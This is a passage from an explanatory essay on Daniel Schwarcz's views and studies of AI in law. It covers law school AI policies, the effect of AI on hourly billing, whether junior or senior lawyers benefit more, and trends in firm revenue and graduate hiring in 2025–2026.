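| First-year private study | No AI | AI allowed for self-tutoring and class preparation | AI allowed for background questions and practice problems |
| First-year exams | Closed-book, AI physically out of reach | No AI by default | In class, without internet, electronic files or apps |
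| First-year legal writing | No AI | No AI by default in graded work, but classes will cover it | Classes teach students to use AI and judge its output |
| Second and third years | Training through practice | No AI by default in graded work, plus courses on AI | Several courses on AI |

Berkeley's policy, which took effect in the summer of 2026, forbids students to use AI to brainstorm, outline, draft, revise, translate or even correct the grammar of work for credit. According to Daily Journal's *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026), it also bars them from uploading readings, slides and recordings, which limits what an AI tutor can do. Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley professor who helped write the policy, told the New York Times that the old rules had allowed brainstorming and grammar correction, and that students accused of misconduct kept saying they had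 only corrected their grammar (interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, 2026). His central argument, which is close to Schwarcz's, is that people without basic skills of analysis cannot recognize good analysis from an AI.

Berkeley's default covers all three years, although any professor can opt out without giving a reason. The default is therefore stricter than Schwarcz's proposal for second- and third-year students, but it is looser for first-year students because they may use AI as a tutor.

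Tobin and Irwin, in *Do Law School AI Bans Teach The Wrong Lesson?*, object that default rules shape a school's culture even when professors can opt out. They argue that lawyers increasingly have to direct and judge AI's work, and that students can learn to do this only by practicing under supervision. They also call the grammar rule cruel to students with dyslexia. They would set rules for each assignment, and they accept closed-book exams and some first-semester writing without AI. Their position is fairly close to that of Schwarcz, who also wants supervised practice but would start it later.

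One of their arguments fails. They point out that every lawyer sanctioned for AI-fabricated content studied under an AI-free curriculum, but so did nearly every other practicing lawyer, because most finished law school before ChatGPT existed.

Chicago's plan is harder for Schwarcz to answer. In its strategy statement of July 6, the University of Chicago Law School (2026) agrees that students are least able to judge AI output in their first year, and it bans laptops, tablets and phones from core first-year classes, with some exceptions. But it teaches AI in first-year legal research and writing, because many students spend the following summer in jobs where employers expect them to use it. Under Schwarcz's plan, those students would first use AI for legal work on the job, before any professor had taught them how.

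A law school could test the first-year ban with the design Schwarcz used in 2017. The school would allow AI for private study in some randomly assigned sections and forbid it in others, then compare the students on AI-free exams in classes they share. It would have to trust students to follow the rule at home. Chicago is applying its pilot to every first-year section in 2026–27, so it will have no such comparison.

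## Junior lawyers, billing and the future of legal practice

Law firms have adopted AI more slowly than people predicted in 2023, and skeptics conclude that it was oversold. In an early 2026 op-ed for Insurance Thought Leadership, Schwarcz replies that the skeptics have the timing wrong: older models often slowed lawyers down or made their work worse, so firms had good reason to hold back, but he thinks the tools in his 2024 trial changed that. He expects early adopters to set new standards of quality and speed, and firms that keep waiting to fall behind.

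In Schwarcz's own GPT-4 trial, participants worked faster on all four tasks with no significant drop in grades, so weak tools can't be the only thing that held firms back.

Hourly billing is probably another reason firms are slow to adopt AI. A firm that bills by the hour earns less on a job when it works faster, so it has little financial reason to adopt AI until clients start comparing firms. Schwarcz predicts that billing, staffing, training and even expectations of partners will come under pressure, but he doesn't propose a new billing model.

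### What AI does to an hourly bill

In an example with invented figures, an associate bills $500 an hour and needs ten hours for a memo, so the client pays $5,000. With AI the memo takes 7.5 hours, and the client pays $3,750 at the same rate. The firm loses $1,250 unless it fills the spare 2.5 hours with other paid work, raises the rate to about $667, or charges a fixed price.

Now suppose the memo is also 20 percent better. By the definition in Schwarcz's trials, productivity has risen 60 percent. The associate still worked 7.5 hours. The rest of the gain is in quality, which an hourly bill doesn't measure. A client who mistook the 60 percent for a gain in speed alone would expect the memo in 6.25 hours, at a cost of $3,125.

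In practice the firm may lose less than $1,250, because firms don't collect everything their lawyers record. In January, LawNext (2026) covered a report on the state of the legal market which found that firms collect on average 85.6 percent of the value of associates' work. At that rate, the firm would collect $4,280 for the ten-hour memo. If AI removes the hours the firm would have written off anyway, and the client pays the shorter bill in full, the firm loses $530. AI could cut nearly an hour and a half from the memo before the firm lost any revenue. This gives firms some room to adopt AI without changing how they bill.

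### Who gains more, junior or senior lawyers

Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association in May 2026 that there was a "positive story" for junior associates. He said AI could help those who struggle with unfamiliar law to understand it and then do better in meetings and arguments.

Schwarcz also thinks AI could give junior lawyers feedback. He got very little when he practiced law, because the lawyers above him charged so much for their time. He told the ABA Journal in February that young lawyers still hand in a draft, later see a slightly different version, and guess from the changes what the partner wanted.

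Feedback will be harder to automate in a firm than in a law school. The AI in Schwarcz's grading study did best with a detailed rubric, and partners don't normally write one for a client memo. The AI may also lack the partner's knowledge of the client. Standard skills are a better place to start. Engelland's (2026) report from the Legalweek conference, *Move over, “Death of the billable hour”*, describes simulated depositions in which associates practice cross-examination, deal with objections and get AI feedback as they go. Kate Orr of the law firm Orrick said these let associates fail in private, whereas previously they often failed in front of partners.

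Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to get "a lot more" out of AI than junior lawyers. Much of their job is already to read someone else's draft, decide whether it is good, and send it back with a missing case or counterargument, and he thinks people should use AI the same way. They also risk less by using it, because their writing and drafting skills are already established.

In early 2025 he had said nearly the opposite. According to the interview reprinted by Xira, he thought junior lawyers and those new to an area of law benefited most from AI, while it could hold back strong performers by leading them to rely on it too much. That matched the leveling effect in his GPT-4 studies.

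The two views are compatible up to a point. Schwarcz's trials compared weaker and stronger students, and even the best students lacked a senior lawyer's years of experience reviewing other people's work. The studies also measured gains in different ways. A strong lawyer's work has less room to improve, so AI may raise its quality very little and still save a lot of time. In the GPT-4 trial, fast and slow workers saved about the same share of their time. With the newer tools, the leveling effect faded. But none of this shows that senior lawyers gain more than junior ones, and only a trial with experienced lawyers could show that.

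If Schwarcz is right about senior lawyers, firms have to keep producing them, but he doubts they will try very hard. "Many law firms don't care about the long-term development of their lawyers," he said in May, admitting that this was a little cynical. His former firm, Ropes & Gray, does give its junior lawyers 400 hours to learn AI, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (October 2026). At the $500 rate in the example, those hours would be worth $200,000 in billings for each associate. But Schwarcz is worried about whether junior lawyers will learn to judge legal work, which is a different skill from using AI.

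### His forecasts since 2025

In the February 2025 interview, Schwarcz said the profession was "at the start of a massive transformation" but hesitated to say what it would look like. The possibilities ranged from fully automated legal services to firms with a new ratio of associates to partners and more non-lawyers working with AI. He thought some legal tasks would soon be fully automated, but that human lawyers would remain irreplaceable in interpreting the law and tailoring advice to the client.

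He sounded more worried in Steno's *AI’s Doesn’t Just Produce Faster Legal Work, It Produces Better Work*, the first of two podcast episodes with him. The episode is undated but probably from 2025, because it discusses the March 2025 working paper and came before the second episode, which covers the trial he ran in the fall of 2025 and published in April 2026. He said he worried that within five or ten years AI would really change legal practice and perhaps automate certain jobs completely. He was also working on a system that would give small startups legal advice and "would do everything that a lawyer would do."

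Schwarcz was more cautious in February 2026, when he told the ABA Journal that AI doing legal work independently was "so far away," for technological, practical and regulatory reasons, and that lawyers would not entirely hand over legal tasks or decisions anytime soon. This is hard to reconcile with his comments a year earlier about automating some tasks, unless he meant in 2025 that AI would soon be able to do them and in 2026 that lawyers would not let it.

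That spring, in the second Steno episode, Schwarcz said that AI's judgment would come first in some work, such as drafting wills, and a human would check the result, but that the human element was essential in counseling clients or talking to judges. This is consistent with his February view, since a person still checks the will.

By May he expected more from the technology. Anthropic had just released a model said to make security researchers vastly better at finding unknown flaws in software, and he found it "hard to imagine" that law would not see similar jumps. He acknowledged that progress in law could be harder because developers improve models by rewarding correct answers. This works well in coding, where a program can be tested quickly, but legal questions often have no clear right answer. He was "very confident" that AI would fundamentally transform legal practice, though he called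 this "data-free speculation."

### What AI could do by late 2026

AI's written legal work has improved a great deal since Schwarcz's first forecast, and his expectation that it would improve in jumps looks sound. Wald (2026), in *The End of Legal Scholarship?*, describes an experiment by Andrew Perlman, a law school dean. In December 2024, Perlman had ChatGPT write an article on AI and legal scholarship, and the result read more like an outline. He repeated the exercise with Anthropic's Claude in June 2026 and judged the ideas and prose "far stronger." This is one person's opinion of an article he prompted himself, but it is consistent with the Stanford study in which contracts professors preferred AI's answers to their colleagues'.

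His February forecast looks too cautious for some routine work. A month later, Barclay Blair, who leads AI innovation at the law firm DLA Piper, said at Legalweek that the time needed for due diligence on some financial contracts had fallen from 15–20 hours to two. He said it could realistically fall to zero in the near future.

The regulatory part of the forecast has held up better. On a Lawfare podcast, Narayanan and Curl named three things that keep AI from lowering legal costs: rules against practicing law without a license, the need for human oversight, and an arms race in litigation. If both sides can draft motions cheaply, both can file more, and neither saves money. The licensing rules could also be a problem for Schwarcz's startup adviser, even if its advice is good.

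### Firms' spending, rates and profits

Law firms are paying for AI. LawNext reported a 9.7 percent rise in their technology spending. Rose's *SME firms focus on profit over turnover amid AI spending* (2026) reported that four in five small and mid-sized British firms had set aside money for AI. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reported that Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology positions for its new AI unit. However, budgets and job openings don't show how much lawyers use the tools.

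Billing has so far shown little sign of the pressure. According to Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026), hourly rates were up 7.0 percent from a year earlier and demand for legal work was up 2.7 percent. Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) found that 2026 was on course to be the strongest year since 2021, although the January report had warned of a steep fall in demand around midyear. Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributed the revenue growth to record rate increases, strong demand and higher productivity.

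"Productivity" in these reports means hours billed per lawyer, which is almost the reverse of what Schwarcz measures. A lawyer who finishes a memo in 7.5 hours instead of 10, and takes on no other work, becomes less productive by this measure.

Clients have not pushed hard for a different system either. Matthew Kohel, a partner at Saul Ewing, said at Legalweek that his firm saw no meaningful client-driven move away from hourly billing, whose end people have predicted since the 1990s.

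The op-ed's main prediction, that firms slow to adopt AI will lose out, remains untested. Large firms pulled ahead of midsize ones in the second quarter, but Thomson Reuters did not sort firms by how much they use AI, and large firms differ from midsize ones in many other ways.

### Hiring of new graduates

Staffing has changed more than billing, though the figures are mixed.

| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
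|---|---|---|
| Entry-level associates hired by the 200 top-ranked US firms | 7,489 (2022) | 7,426 |
| Graduates hired by firms of more than 500 lawyers | about 7,130 (Class of 2024) | 6,588 (Class of 2025) |
| Share of associate hires who came straight from law school | 46% (2023 and 2024) | 38% |
| Average number of second-year students in an office's summer program | 10 (2022 and 2023) | 8 |

The first row comes from Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026), which notes that these firms grew strongly over the same years. The second comes from Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Employment for the Class of 2025*, a report by NALP, an association of legal career professionals. The fall it shows was the first at the largest firms since the Class of 2014. Gray asks whether this is a correction after some extraordinary hiring years or a lasting shift driven partly by generative AI.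 The class as a whole had the second-highest employment rate that NALP has recorded.

AI probably explains little of the fall in that class. Large firms hire mainly through their summer programs, which they fill long in advance. Above the Law noted that firms had already cut back summer recruiting in 2023 and 2024, before wide use of the tools that Schwarcz thinks made the difference. Firms also did not turn away the students they had taken on. NALP (2026) found that 97 percent of second-year students in the 2025 summer programs got job offers, the same as the year before.

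Firms' preference for experience is more worrying for juniors. The third row comes from ABA Journal's *Firms are pivoting toward associates with more experience, new report says*, which also reports that 49 percent of associates hired in 2025 came from other firms. A December report by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting, which Above the Law also cites, found that most firms planned to favor experienced associates over new graduates through 2027. This fits Schwarcz's remark about long-term development. A firm that trains a beginner may lose that lawyer to a competitor, so each firm would rather hire lawyers whom other firms have trained. If AI makes experienced lawyers more valuable, firms will have even more reason to do this.

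LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) describes MinterEllison as the first major Australian firm to admit that AI is reducing its graduate hiring.

### The case that firms will need more juniors

Gary Wingens, chair of the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, thinks the pessimists are wrong. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Won’t Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026), he cites the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal because it became worth using in more places. Wingens expects AI to increase the demand for legal work in the same way. He thinks clients will go ahead with projects and lawsuits that used to cost too much, and will need more lawyers as AI helps them do more business. He also expects firms to want more juniors, because juniors with AI can take on work that once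 needed someone more senior.

His best example is a client who had turned down a large project because of its price. With AI the firm cut the expected cost by about 70 percent, even though its hourly rates had risen since, and the project brought in revenue the firm would not otherwise have had.

Wingens's argument depends on firms finding much more work. If every project became 70 percent cheaper, as in the same example, a firm would need more than three times as many projects to earn the same revenue. It would need even more to keep its lawyers equally busy, because with higher hourly rates, the hours per project must have fallen by over 70 percent. Wingens also concedes that clients will do more routine work themselves, and that on smaller matters a senior lawyer can sometimes do the junior's task alone. One would expect the latter if Schwarcz is right that senior lawyers get the most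 out of AI. Wingens discloses his own interest in the question, as the head of a firm with two sons in legal practice and a third starting law school.

The 2026 figures support half of his argument. Demand is growing, and Thomson Reuters found that associates and non-equity partners (partners who don't own a share of the firm) are doing most of the extra work. But so far firms haven't hired more graduates to meet it. Taylor expects the largest firms' hiring to fall again with the Class of 2026, because their 2025 summer programs were smaller. Firms recruited most of those students in 2024, so hiring from the Class of 2027 will be the first to show how firms recruit now that they have the newer tools.
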